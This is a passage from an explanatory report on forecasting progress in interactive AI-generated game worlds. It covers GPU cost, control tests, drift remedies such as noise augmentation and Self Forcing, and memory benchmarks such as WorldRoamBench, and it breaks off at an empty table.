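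Limiting each player to three minutes a day would cut the annual bill to between $18 million and $37 million. Odyssey's preview had a two-minute limit, which its team attributed mostly to GPU bills, according to Rubloff's *Odyssey Unveils Interactive Video*. Such limits complicate forecasts of duration, because users can't tell whether a session is short because the world would become incoherent if it continued or because the company doesn't want to pay for another minute.

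Sharing a GPU among players lowers the price per player but slows the response. The small FastFrames model produces four frames in 36 milliseconds, or about 111 frames per second, so in principle one B200 could serve four people at 24 frames per second by taking them in turn. Each round would take 144 milliseconds, and someone who pressed a key at the wrong moment would wait for most of it. This ignores memory and the overhead of switching between players. A developer who quotes a low price and a low latency may therefore not be able to offer both together.

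Higher resolutions and frame rates raise the cost again. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), which introduced a model that runs on one H100, estimated that simply applying current methods to a 4K stream at 60 frames per second would require more than 100,000 tokens per second. To remember an hour of it, the model would have to consult well over 100 million tokens. The company called this "neither feasible nor economically viable" on the hardware of October 2025. Such a stream has about 52 times as many pixels per second as 832×480 video at 24 frames per second, so developers could use a large efficiency gain to improve the picture rather than lower the price.

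### The promise of a special chip

In 2024 Decart and Etched, the companies behind Oasis, planned to cut costs with Sohu, a chip Etched was designing to run only transformers, the type of network used in Oasis and in chatbots. *No Game Engine Required* reported that the developers planned to move Oasis from Nvidia's H100s to Sohu. According to TechPowerUp, eight Sohu cards would serve 65 players instead of five, a thirteenfold gain. The companies usually claimed a tenfold gain.

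Siddharth Garg, a professor at New York University, agreed that custom chips could improve performance but was "very skeptical about a 10x improvement just from smarter or more specialized design", according to NYU Tandon's *This AI-generated version of Minecraft may represent the future*.

Etched (2026) announced on June 30, 2026 that it had working hardware and more than $1 billion in signed contracts. It said its systems were running DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Mamba, which are known for text, and mentioned no world model. Mamba isn't a transformer, so the hardware seems less specialised than the 2024 plan implied. A day later, eWeek's *Etched’s AI Chip Contracts Top $1B Ahead of First Shipments* (2026) noted that the company had named no customers and released no independent benchmarks. By August, the first chips were in use in a trading firm's data centre, according to Darth Sahara's *Стартап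 Etched за 26 дней удвоил оценку до $21 млрд* (2026).

A published comparison of the same world model on Etched's and Nvidia's hardware, at equal quality and latency, would test whether Garg was right. Investors' clear belief in the chip doesn't settle the question. Meanwhile, better software has cut latency more than tenfold on ordinary GPUs.

### Which trend to extrapolate

The best data series for a forecaster is the time a model of fixed size takes to respond on fixed hardware. Chou and colleagues ran several models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same B200 GPU. CausVid, a method from December 2024, took 662 milliseconds, Causal Forcing++ took 272, and FastFrames, from November 2026, took 36. Response time therefore fell by a factor of 18 in 23 months, halving every five and a half months. FastFrames also had a slightly higher VBench score than CausVid.

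Progress will probably be slower over the next two years. So far it has come in jumps, and Self Forcing, a 2025 method, took 717 milliseconds, longer than CausVid in the same test. Nearly four fifths of the time that FastFrames saved over Causal Forcing++ came from replacing the decoder and the cache update, which together now take 3 milliseconds. Almost all of the remaining 36 milliseconds go to two denoising steps. Removing one would save at most 16 milliseconds, and when the Apple team tried a single step with Causal Forcing++, the picture became much worse. Further gains will have to come from faster chips and from passes through the network that need less computation.

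Other parts of the speed property are harder to extrapolate. Frame rates will level off because few people need more than 60 frames per second, and network delay depends on distance. Cost should fall as models need less GPU time, but how fast is a guess. If a free game earns 5 cents per hour of play, Odyssey's cost would have to fall by a factor of 20 to 40 for the game to break even. That would happen around the second half of 2027 if the cost halved every five and a half months from 2025, or in 2029 or 2030 if it halved once a year. Both estimates assume that players remain satisfied with 2025 picture quality.

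## What it means for a user to control a generated world

Control, the second of the five properties, means that the world responds correctly to the user's input. If a user presses the left arrow key and the camera swings right 50 milliseconds later, the latency is excellent but the world is still unplayable.

### The same moment with a different key

Control is a counterfactual property, which means that it depends on what would have happened if the user had done something else. Suppose the shiba inu is standing in front of the log cabin, the user presses W and the dog walks forward. Whether the key press caused this depends on what the dog would have done from the same spot if the user had pressed S. The test from the definition of a world model, that a different action must change the distribution, therefore applies here too, but over the next n frames. With h for everything that has happened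 so far and a and a′ for two possible actions, it requires

p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ | h, a) ≠ p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₙ | h, a′)

The futures must also fit the actions. If pressing W turned the sky green and pressing S turned it purple, the model would satisfy the inequality, but the user would not be steering the dog. An action also shouldn't change unrelated parts of the world, so turning the dog around shouldn't add a chimney to the cabin.

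A single session can't demonstrate control, because the user sees only one of the possible futures. It can even make a model that ignores the keyboard look controllable. Dogs filmed on a path mostly trot along it, so such a model would usually show the dog moving forward when the user pressed W. Steering the dog off the path is more informative, because a model is less likely to produce that movement without using the keyboard input.

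Two runs can also differ by chance even when the user presses the same key, which makes the test harder. Engineers with access to the model can use the same random noise in both runs, so any difference comes from the key. A subscriber can only repeat each choice several times and check whether the results vary more between different keys than between runs with the same key.

### Four levels of control

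| Level | Example | Two inputs that should lead to different futures |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The arrow keys turn the view in Project Genie | Turn left, or turn right |
| Character | The W, A, S and D keys move the shiba inu | Walk to the cabin, or stand still |
| Objects | A visitor bumps into a ball and it rolls away | Walk into the ball, or walk past it |
| Rules and events | A typed sentence gives a mouse wings | Type "it starts to snow", or "the sun comes out" |

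Camera control is the easiest kind of control to check because, in a motionless scene, geometry determines how anything the user has already seen should look after the camera turns. But Google still listed camera latency among the problems it was working on in November 2026.

Object control is harder because there is no key for "roll the ball". The example comes from Google's interview with the leaders of the Genie project, who say the ball rolls "when the model is doing a good job". The user controls only the walking, and the model has to infer that the walker has reached the ball and predict how the ball moves when bumped.

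凤凰网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026) describes a video in which a Genie 4 tester typed events into a scene of a Victorian tea table with a mouse in a suit. The tester typed that a porcupine walks by and that the mouse grows wings and flies. The mouse grew wings, took off and landed on a coffee cup, and a row of porcupines walked past behind it. The typed events changed what happened, but the result didn't quite match the request, which was for one porcupine. The tester could also steer the mouse from the keyboard and switch between first-person and third-person views.

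Changing a rule requires more than adding an event, because the rule has to keep applying. A porcupine needs to walk by only once, but if the user types that gravity is now weaker, every later jump should be higher. One of Project Genie's ready-made worlds has a version of rock paper scissors played with objects on a desk. Google says its language model, Gemini, acts as the referee, so the game's rules are at least partly outside the world model.

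Developers don't reach these levels in a fixed order. Genie 3 could produce a new character from a typed sentence while the range of actions an agent could perform directly was still constrained, as Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged. They added that the agent doesn't necessarily carry out the typed events itself. If a user types "the door opens", the door may open without anyone touching it. This would suit a film-maker but wouldn't help teach an agent to open doors.

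### Learning from recorded inputs

Ordinary video doesn't show which keys were pressed, so the direct way to teach a model what each key does is to record key presses alongside the video. Microsoft's WHAM, described in Nature in 2025, learned from Bleeding Edge, a team combat game made by a Microsoft studio. Microsoft had more than seven years' worth of continuous play, recorded with the player's controller inputs for each frame. WHAM therefore learned the effects of actual buttons, so a user with a controller can know what each one does.

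Footage recorded with player inputs mostly comes from games whose owners chose to collect it, so it covers a limited range of worlds. WHAM, for example, generates only Bleeding Edge. A developer who wants to generate all kinds of worlds has far more footage without inputs than with them.

AI agents can also produce the recordings. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) trains world models on the play of agents that have already learned the game. The software chooses every move, so the correct labels require no extra work. But this again requires a working game for the agents to play.

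### Genie 1 and latent actions

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, showed how to train the first Genie on videos that had no record of what the player pressed. The videos showed hundreds of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps along ledges. The team collected 55 million 16-second clips from the internet and kept the best 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. The clips ran at 10 frames per second and at only 160×90 pixels.

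Genie has three parts:

- The video tokenizer, with 200 million parameters, compresses each frame into tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 codes, which makes it similar to a word from a small vocabulary.
- The latent action model, with 300 million parameters, works out what the player might have done between one frame and the next.
- The dynamics model, with 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the tokens of the next frame from the earlier frames and the action.

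The latent action model is what makes unlabelled video usable. It consists of an encoder E, a decoder D and a rounding step Q, and training makes the decoder's prediction x̂ₜ₊₁ as close as possible to the real next frame:

ãₜ = Q(E(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁))

x̂ₜ₊₁ = D(x₁, …, xₜ, ã₁, …, ãₜ)

The encoder receives the frame that the decoder has to predict, but it can't simply pass that frame along, because Q replaces its output with the nearest of eight codes. A code carries only three bits, too few to describe a picture of 14,400 pixels but enough to identify which of eight kinds of change took place. The decoder has to infer the rest from the earlier frames. In a platform game, the most useful thing to know is usually what the character did, so each code ã, called a latent action, comes to stand for a move such as "left" or "jump".

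After training, the engineers discard the latent action model except for its eight codes. A player supplies a starting picture, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, and chooses one of the codes, numbered 0 to 7. The dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens, the tokenizer's decoder turns them into a picture, and the player chooses again. Nobody knows in advance what each code does, so players have to find out, which Bruce and colleagues compare to learning the buttons on a new controller. They report that each code kept its meaning across starting pictures.

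Genie's dynamics model fills in masked tokens, as WHAMM does, but needs 25 passes for each frame. This helps explain why Genie generated about one frame per second, so generating one second of play at the training videos' frame rate took about ten seconds.

The training doesn't guarantee that a latent action is something a player did. If clouds often darkened the screen without warning, the model might use one of its eight codes for clouds. One experiment suggests that the model mostly learned real actions. Bruce and colleagues trained a separate 2.5-billion-parameter model on videos of robot arms, without using the recorded commands. Some of its codes consistently meant "down", "up" and "left" across different starting pictures.

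The second experiment used CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered. The latent action model labelled videos of expert play with its codes, and an agent learned to predict which code the expert would choose. The researchers then mapped the codes to real buttons using a small sample of expert play with known inputs. With as few as 200 examples, the agent solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's true actions. The mapping did not depend on what was on screen, so it could not have worked if a code had meant "jump" in one place and "left" in another.

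Recorded and latent actions can also work together. Bruce and colleagues describe an earlier project, VPT, which had people label a limited amount of video with their inputs, trained a network to infer inputs from pictures, and used that network to label videos from the internet. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* compares the two approaches by rebuilding Genie in two versions, one with latent actions and one with the agent's recorded actions. Using recorded actions removes any uncertainty about whether the model inferred them correctly.

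### Measuring whether a model obeys

Bruce and colleagues also devised a measure of control that follows the counterfactual definition closely. They take a real video, infer its latent actions and have Genie generate the video again from the same starting frame. They then generate it once more with random actions. The measure is

ΔₜPSNR = PSNR(xₜ, x̂ₜ) − PSNR(xₜ, x̂′ₜ)

Here xₜ is the real frame at time t, x̂ₜ the frame generated with the inferred actions and x̂′ₜ the frame generated with random ones. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how closely two pictures match, in decibels. A model that ignored its actions would score about zero. A difference of 10 decibels is a tenfold difference in squared error, so a score of 1.91 means random actions increase the error by roughly 55%.

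The table compares smaller versions of Genie whose latent action models took different inputs. FVD, or Fréchet Video Distance, is a standard measure of how far generated videos are from real ones.

| Training videos | Input to the latent action model | FVD (lower is better) | ΔₜPSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform games | Tokens | 38.8 | 1.33 |
| Platform games | Pixels | 40.1 | 1.91 |
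| Robots | Tokens | 257.8 | 1.65 |
| Robots | Pixels | 136.4 | 2.07 |

In one small comparison by Bruce and colleagues on platform games, the version with slightly better video had clearly worse control. This is direct evidence that a forecaster can't infer control from video quality. Bruce and colleagues suspect that compressing the frames into tokens loses some information about movement. They also found that larger models had lower training loss, but training loss measures prediction error and doesn't show whether users can control larger models better.

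The team calculated ΔₜPSNR at the fourth frame, less than half a second into the video, so it doesn't measure whether an action has the right consequences later. Because it compares pixels, an action that scrolls the whole background affects the score much more than one that opens a small door. The score would also rise if random actions produced garbage.

Several 2025 papers on imitations of Minecraft used a more intuitive method. Researchers generate video from a known list of key presses and mouse movements, then use a separate network to infer those inputs from the video alone. The more often the network is correct, the more closely the video followed the inputs. Microsoft's Mineworld and the first version of Matrix-Game both used this method, and Matrix-Game reported better control than Oasis or Mineworld on a benchmark its developers designed. The method requires a network that can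 recognise the inputs, which is feasible for Minecraft's controls but much harder for arbitrary typed instructions.

Google's launch pages for Genie 3 and Genie 4 include no score of either kind, so the public evidence about control in the best-known systems consists of demonstrations and lists of known problems. Google DeepMind says its Genie 4 recordings show real-time interactions but that it shortened the sequences, so viewers can't use them to judge how long a typed instruction takes to work.

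### Typed events: from demonstration to product

Steering a generated world with sentences predates Google's Genie 3. *Towards General World Model with Natural Language Actions and Video States* (2024) presented a model that generates video in response to instructions in ordinary language. Genie 3 is a better case for forecasters because its dates are clear.

On August 5, 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter introduced "promptable world events", which let a user of Genie 3 change the weather or add objects and characters. Visitors to the web page could choose a setting and an event and watch the result, but only a small group of academics and creators received access to the model itself.

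Project Genie opened to paying subscribers in the United States on January 29, 2026, almost six months later. It ran on Genie 3, but Rivas and colleagues listed promptable events among the features "not yet included". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* also reported that promptable events were missing.

Google released the feature to subscribers on November 18, 2026, US time, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google offered it with both Genie 4 and Genie 3. Developers could build it into their own software a day later, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*.

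Typed events took more than fifteen months to get from demonstration to product, although Genie 3 could produce them from the start. They existed by the end of 2025 but subscribers couldn't yet use them, so whether a forecast for that date was right depended on which of the two it predicted. The January announcement doesn't explain why they were left out. Cost and safety are both plausible reasons. Google screens all of Project Genie's inputs and outputs, and a sentence typed mid-session has to be screened while the world keeps running.

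### A language model as director

Some events that a user types in require more than one change to the picture. If a stove catches fire in a restaurant kitchen, smoke should follow, the sprinklers should come on and the cooks should react. 凤凰网 uses a similar example to explain why Google combined Genie 4 with Gemini. A model that predicts frames can generate a convincing fire but leave out its consequences.

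Google's solution is to divide the work between two models. Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the scene and breaks the goal into steps, and Genie 4 generates the frames. Gemini then checks the frames and revises the plan if the step failed or the user has intervened (Mynavi News; ETV Bharat, *Google Launches Genie 4*, 2026). In the kitchen, the first step might be "flames rise from the pan" and the second "smoke gathers under the ceiling". If the user puts a lid on the pan after the first step, Gemini should drop the sprinklers from the plan.

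In a related robotics experiment, a larger Gemini model passed its steps to Genie 4 as text captions. The action aₜ in the formula then has two sources, the user's keyboard and Gemini's captions. If a step fails, Gemini can change only what comes next.

This arrangement should make long chains of cause and effect more reliable. ETV Bharat calls the improvement large, but neither it nor Google's launch pages give success rates with and without Gemini.

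The arrangement also makes control harder to judge. Google says that Gemini can trigger events automatically as the user explores, so a change in the world may be unrelated to the user's actions. A fair counterfactual test would have to turn off these automatic events. Captions can also hide a lack of control. When Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested SIMA, Google's agent for virtual worlds, in Genie 3, the world model received only the agent's movements, not its goal, so the movements must have contributed if the agent reached the goal. But when a caption describes the dog reaching the porch, the dog may get there regardless of which keys the user presses.

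Google DeepMind expects to go further in this direction. In its launch post, quoted in The Indian Express, the company calls for "hybrid world models" that combine generated pictures with "the logical, structured reasoning of code and language models". Interactive world models were supposed to replace game engines, but if code eventually stores the state of the world, the system will begin to resemble one, and rules will be easier to enforce.

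### Worlds with several agents

Like Genie 3, Genie 4 has trouble simulating several independent agents in one environment. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds* reported in August 2025 that such simulations weren't yet reliable, and the Google DeepMind page for Genie 4 also includes interactions with users in this limitation.

An independent agent is one whose actions come from outside the model, such as a second player or another AI system. The generated world has to respond correctly to all of these agents together. Genie 4 can fill a railway platform with people, but a background crowd only has to behave plausibly.

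The number of joint actions grows quickly as players are added. Four players with eight possible actions each have 8⁴, or 4,096, joint actions at every step. Genie 1's design could not properly represent even two players, because the model has only eight codes for everything that happens between two frames. Two characters who can each go left, go right or stand still already have nine joint moves.

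The counterfactual test also becomes stricter. If one player turns left instead of right, that player's view should change at once, and another player's view should change only if the first player is visible in it. If they meet, both views must show the same encounter. Researchers have built multiplayer world models for particular games, including the browser game described earlier that runs on a single B200. A general world model has to pass the same test in places where no one has played, so there are no recordings of how two players behave there.

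## How long a generated world lasts and what it remembers

A world that responds correctly to every key press can still dissolve into blur after a minute, or replace a building while the user is looking elsewhere. Blur is a failure of duration and a swapped building is a failure of memory, the third and fourth of the five properties. Developers often describe both with a single figure in seconds or minutes, and that figure can come from any of three clocks:

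- Session length is how long the system lets a user continue before it stops or resets.
- Coherence span is how long the world stays free of visible breakdown.
- Memory span is how far back the model can recall something that has left the view.

Suppose a user starts a three-minute session in the meadow. At second 10 the user turns away from a woodpile beside the cabin, then looks back at second 50 and finds a stone wall there instead. At second 100 the grass begins to smear into green streaks, and it stays that way until the session ends. The session length is 180 seconds, the coherence span is about 100 seconds, and the memory span is less than 40 seconds. Someone watching only for blur would have missed the change from woodpile to wall, since the wall can look just as sharp.

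Session length depends partly on GPU costs, as with Odyssey's two-minute limit. The coherence and memory spans depend on the model, and engineers have improved them with different methods.

### Why generated worlds drift

In the simplest kind of training, called teacher forcing, the model receives real video frames and learns to predict the next one. Each new example starts from real frames again, however bad the last prediction was. During play, the model has to continue from its own output, which contains small errors of a kind that were absent from its training data. These errors accumulate and cause visible drift. *Rolling Forcing* (2025), a paper on generating long videos, calls this gap between training and use exposure bias.

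*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of drift in GameNGen, the Google system that reproduces the shooter Doom. The researchers generated 50 frames in which the player stands still, so the picture should have stayed almost the same. In a version of the model without protection against drift, the picture deteriorated quickly after 20 to 30 frames, or 1 to 1.5 seconds at GameNGen's 20 frames per second.

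### What an hour would require

A toy calculation gives a sense of how reliable a model has to be. Suppose each frame has the same small probability p of breaking the world, regardless of what happened before, and a broken world never recovers. The chance of surviving n frames is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

which equals one half when p is about 0.693/n. Two minutes at 24 frames per second is 2,880 frames, so even odds of lasting that long require p to be about 2.4 in 10,000. An hour is 86,400 frames and requires about 8 in a million, which is 30 times lower. A model that had even odds of lasting two minutes would reach the hour about once in a billion attempts.

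Real errors aren't independent, though, because a flawed frame makes the next one more likely to be flawed. Errors also depend on what the user does, since the model has more to get wrong when the user turns around or types in a complicated event. A world can also recover. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve interactive world models, found that picture quality often collapsed partway through a run and then partly returned.

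A second toy model allows for both growth and recovery by tracking the size of the error. Let eₜ be the error at frame t, ε the new error that each frame adds, and λ the factor by which the model passes on the error it inherits:

eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + ε

If λ is 0.99, the model removes 1% of the inherited error in each frame, and the total error never exceeds 100 times ε. If λ is 1.01, the total error passes that level after 70 frames, or about three seconds, and reaches almost 12,000 times ε after 20 seconds.

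If frames fail independently, making each one 30 times more reliable extends a world's life from two minutes to an hour. But in the second calculation, with λ at 1.01, making each frame 30 times more accurate adds only about 14 seconds. Pushing λ below 1 matters more there, because the world model then corrects inherited errors instead of amplifying them. Such a model could in principle run for hours without much better individual frames. Most research on drift aims to get λ below 1, even when it doesn't use this notation.

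### Practising on damaged frames

Valevski and colleagues built GameNGen from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that turns text into still pictures. They replaced the text input with the player's key presses and gave the model its last 64 frames as history. For training data, they had an AI agent learn to play Doom and took 70 million examples from recordings of its games.

To counter drift, they added random noise to the past frames during training. The amount ranged from none to heavy, and the model received the noise level as an extra input. Because it had to produce a clean next frame from noisy past ones, the model learned to correct flaws in those frames instead of copying them.

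To test the remedy, the team trained one model with the noise and one without, for 200,000 steps each. Both models continued 512 recorded games that they hadn't trained on, for 64 frames. Without noise, quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, and adding noise prevented this. The comparison isolates the effect of the noise well, but 64 frames is only 3.2 seconds of play. Comparing generated frames with real ones also wouldn't measure longer runs well, because small differences in walking speed soon make the frames differ even when both look fine.

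For longer runs, the team asked ten people to watch short clips of the simulation next to clips of the real game and pick the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, when guessing would give 50%. In 150 more comparisons, using 3-second clips from after 5 to 10 minutes of play, the judges were right exactly half the time.

With 150 comparisons the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the later clips weren't necessarily more convincing than the early ones. But severe drift would have been obvious, and the judges apparently saw none. This is good evidence for a coherence span of at least five minutes, in one game with low-resolution graphics. The test doesn't measure memory, because nobody watching a three-second clip can tell whether the corridor behind the player has changed in the last minute. Valevski and colleagues also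 report that they themselves could often identify the real game within a few seconds, because they knew the simulation's weaknesses.

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea by giving every element of the sequence its own random noise level during training, so the model learns to continue from any mixture of clean and noisy material. A clip generator normally gives the entire video one noise level and lowers it step by step, while teacher forcing uses clean past frames and a noisy next one. Chen and colleagues report that their model could generate videos longer than those it trained on, at lengths where the methods they compared it with broke down.

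*Causal-rCM* (2026) identifies a weakness in both methods, which is that artificial noise doesn't match the errors a model actually makes. Random speckle is easy to produce, but a model's own errors are more like a sky that gradually darkens or an extra leg that appears on a dog and stays there.

### Practising on its own mistakes

Self Forcing, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, trains the model on the errors it actually makes. The model generates a whole video during training, in chunks, just as it would during play. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026), which builds on the method, writes one round of this as

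x̂ᵢ = G(zᵢ; C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁, c)

Cᵢ = G_KV(x̂ᵢ; C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁, c)

In the top line, the model G turns random noise zᵢ into chunk i, using the prompt c and the cached results for all earlier chunks. In the bottom line, the same network computes cache entries for the new chunk for the next chunk to use, and neither step uses real frames.

Training normally compares a prediction with the correct answer, but no real footage exists of what follows a chunk the model invented. Self Forcing avoids this problem by using distribution matching distillation, the method behind CausVid. This method compares the student's videos as a whole with the teacher's, so it doesn't need a correct next frame.

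Self Forcing reduced drift but didn't end it. *Rolling Forcing* reports that severe errors still accumulate once a video runs past the length used in training. In effect, the model has been trained to recover from errors in the first few seconds but not from those in the third minute.

Self Forcing may also be limited because its training doesn't trace errors back to earlier chunks. *Connected Self Forcing* explains that training treats the cached history as fixed to keep the computation manageable. If a blur in chunk 5 began as a faint haze in chunk 2, training adjusts how the model generates chunk 5 from a hazy history, but it doesn't use the blur to adjust how the model generates chunk 2.

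*Trajectory Forcing* (2026) cites evidence of another cause. In the work it cites, colours shifted and pictures blurred even after engineers had removed the mismatch between training and use. The paper points out that current methods keep only the finished version of each past chunk and discard the intermediate stages of denoising, which could also help the model.

*End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that needs no teacher. The method simulates the model's own errors on the past frames of real videos, so a correct next frame is still available for comparison. The authors report quality similar to that of distilled models and better consistency in longer videos, which they credit to training at the videos' full length. Together with the finding from *Rolling Forcing*, this suggests that coherence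 spans will grow roughly as fast as developers can afford to train on longer sequences, which is expensive but not obviously prohibitive.

### Coherent without a memory

GameNGen can run for minutes although it remembers only the last 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds of play. Much of the game's state persists longer than that because the screen displays it. The ammunition and health counters are always visible, and the model can infer the player's location from the current view. Valevski and colleagues think it can also guess from the counters whether the player has already defeated the enemies in an area.

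Such guesses can be wrong. If a player keeps firing in an empty room, GameNGen may make an enemy appear, because the agent in the training games usually fired when enemies were present.

A longer history didn't help much. The team trained versions with between 1 and 64 past frames and compared their predictions with the real game, using PSNR, the measure of similarity described earlier. Going from one frame to two raised the score from 20.94 to 22.03 decibels, but going from 4 to 64 raised it only from 22.26 to 22.36. The small gain may reflect the limits of PSNR more than the value of memory. Most next frames closely resemble the current one, so a model can score well on average and still fail on the rare frame that shows a room the player left a minute ago.

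Oasis, an imitation of Minecraft, had such a weak memory that Willison lost his world by looking up at the sky. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated* reports that Oasis had trouble remembering the layout of its levels.

The sky is such a good eraser because it looks much the same everywhere in Minecraft. Once the frames available to the model show nothing but blue, they no longer indicate whether the player is standing in a forest or a desert. When the player looks down again, the model has to draw from

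p(xₜ₊₁ | sky, sky, …, sky, look down)

and a forest, a desert and a beach are all reasonable answers. The new landscape can be perfectly sharp, so the coherence clock keeps running. No error has accumulated either. A flawless model with the same history would do the same thing, which is why the remedies for drift don't cure forgetting.

### Four ways to remember more

A model can remember more of its world if it has a longer context, meaning that it uses more past frames to generate each new one. At 24 frames per second, a minute is 1,440 frames and an hour is 86,400. As World Labs explains, each new frame then takes more computation to generate than the one before, so the available computing power limits how much the model can remember.

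Retrieval reduces computation by using only a few old frames. The method by Guo and colleagues includes "history routing", which selects the most relevant past frames for each part of the calculation. If the user turns back toward the cabin, the model should retrieve frames that show the cabin and skip a thousand frames of trees. The model can then use frames from far back with a fixed amount of computation, provided it selects the relevant ones. This is harder when the user has been looking at the sky, because those frames contain little information about which older frames are relevant.

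World Labs addressed this problem with RTFM, the model that runs on a single H100. The system records the position and viewing direction of every frame. To generate a new one, it looks up stored frames from nearby positions and gives only those to the model. When a user returns to the porch after an hour, the model receives the frames from the last visit, and generating a new frame takes about as much compute as it did after a minute. The lookup still works after the user glances at the sky, because the system still has the user's position.

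World Labs claims that this gives RTFM "unbounded persistence", meaning that the world lasts however long a user explores it. The design makes the claim plausible for a motionless place, but the announcement includes a demo and no measurements. Retrieval also preserves mistakes, so a crooked door would presumably stay crooked. Worlds that change are harder, and World Labs lists them as a future extension. If the user opens the cabin door, the store contains frames of the same spot with the door closed and open, and the model can't identify the current ones by position alone.

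Explicit 3D scenes, such as those from Marble, store the shapes themselves, so their memory for geometry has no time limit. The paper on LingBot-World, an open world model discussed below, argues that such methods are mostly confined to static scenes and have trouble with flowing water or pedestrians. This argument comes from a competitor, as does the one from Genie's developers, but every method in this list faces the underlying difficulty. It has to keep a wall where it was and also let a candle burn down while the user is in the next room.

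### Learning to remember for a minute

Robbyant, part of China's Ant Group, tried to teach its LingBot-World model to make better use of an ordinary context, rather than giving it a special store for old frames. The team started with a 14-billion-parameter clip generator and trained it first on 5-second videos, then on gradually longer ones up to 60 seconds (Robbyant Team, 2026, *Advancing Open-source World Models*).

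The choice of training videos also mattered. People filming a walk seldom turn around, so ordinary footage has few examples of a place looking the same on a second visit. The team therefore recorded game players walking in loops and used a game engine to render camera paths that look back at places already visited.

The developers then converted the model to frame-by-frame generation and found that it drifted badly beyond the length of its training videos. To counter this, they used a version of Self Forcing that ran over longer stretches. The real-time model generates 16 frames per second with a latency of under a second, which is slow by the standards of late 2026.

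In the team's demonstrations, landmarks such as Stonehenge kept their structure after up to 60 seconds out of view. The longest training videos were also 60 seconds long, and the two figures may be related. In two other examples, the view changed as it should have. A distant bridge appeared closer after the camera moved forward and turned back to it, and a car that had left the frame reappeared farther down the road. The team also presented a ten-minute video "without significant degradation".

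The same document lists memory and drift among the model's limitations. It says the memory is unstable because it emerges from the context window rather than a dedicated store, and that worlds don't stay coherent long enough for extended gameplay. The demonstrations probably show what the model can do on a good run, which would reconcile them with these limitations. It would take an outside test to find out how often the model performs that well.

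### Going back to check

A revisit test moves the camera away from a place and back again, then checks whether the place is still the same. Earlier tests compared frames taken the same length of time before and after the camera reversed direction. But a model told to turn left for five seconds and then right for five seconds may turn 80 degrees left and 95 degrees right. The two frames then show different parts of the scene, so poor camera control can be mistaken for poor memory.

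Xu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba and three Chinese universities, designed WorldRoamBench to reduce this problem. They find the moment when the camera actually turned back and split the video there. Software then reconstructs each half as a cloud of points in 3D and aligns the two clouds. Retention, the part of the score that measures forgetting, is

S = min(1, σ / δ)

Here δ is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second, and σ is the typical spacing of points within the first cloud. If the woodpile has vanished, its points have no near neighbours in the second cloud, so δ rises and the score falls. The same calculation from the second cloud to the first penalises things that appear only on the return trip, such as the stone wall. The final score combines the two scores and is high only if both are.

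The table gives first-person memory scores out of 100 for runs of different lengths.

| Model | Up to 15 seconds | 15 to 30 seconds | 30 to 60 seconds | Decline, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 (Google) | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 | 23% |
| Lyra 2.0 (Nvidia) | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 | 27% |
| Happy Oyster (Alibaba) | 67.1 | 62.7 | 41.3 | 38% |
| HY-World 1.5 (Tencent) | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 | 51% |

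Of these four, HY-World 1.5 has the second-best memory on short runs and the worst on long ones. A ten-second test, like most of the earlier ones, would not have shown this. Genie 3 can recall things from up to a minute ago, as Google claims, but its scores show that it does so less reliably as the run gets longer.

Even the longest runs are a mild test of memory. In a 60-second walk out and back at a steady pace, the opening view returns after a minute, but the view just before the turn returns almost at once, and the average gap is only 30 seconds. The comparison uses 103 first-person cases in total, so each figure in the table is based on a few dozen. The scores also aren't the percentage of objects remembered, and a scene would lose points even if it had changed for good reason, such as a street after a parked car drove off.

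LingBot-World's developers advertised long-term memory, but the model scored 43.9 for first-person memory across all lengths, tenth of the twelve models. It scored 90.8 for following the user's controls. Its successor, LingBot-World 2.0, scored 52.8 for memory. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), which introduced the successor, claims an "unbounded interaction horizon" with consistent quality. An unbounded horizon means that the model can always generate another frame, but it does not guarantee that the model will remember earlier ones.

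WorldRoamBench also measures coherence. For each video, Xu and colleagues rate the picture in every three-second window and calculate how far the worst window falls below the best. In first-person runs, Genie 3 had the smallest drop in aesthetic quality, at 17%, and the weakest model dropped 44%. LingBot-World 2.0 dropped 25%, compared with 21% for the original, which doesn't support the claim of consistent quality. Some of these drops may come from the scenery, because turning the camera from a flower bed to a blank wall would also lower the rating.

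Genie 3's overall visual quality declined by 5% from the shortest runs to the longest, while its memory declined by 23%. Memory fell more steeply than any other property across the benchmark. Forecasters who look for decay in long demonstration videos are therefore likely to overestimate how well a model remembers.

### The Genie record

Google's Genie models have the longest public record of duration figures, but those figures mix all three kinds of duration. For Genie 2, *Google’s new AI model creates video game worlds in real time* and PetaPixel both give 10 to 20 seconds, while Engadget gives a theoretical limit of 60 seconds and says errors often start much earlier. TechTalks says the model's memory ended at about 10 seconds. The table compares these figures with those for the later models.

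| System | Figure | Clock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
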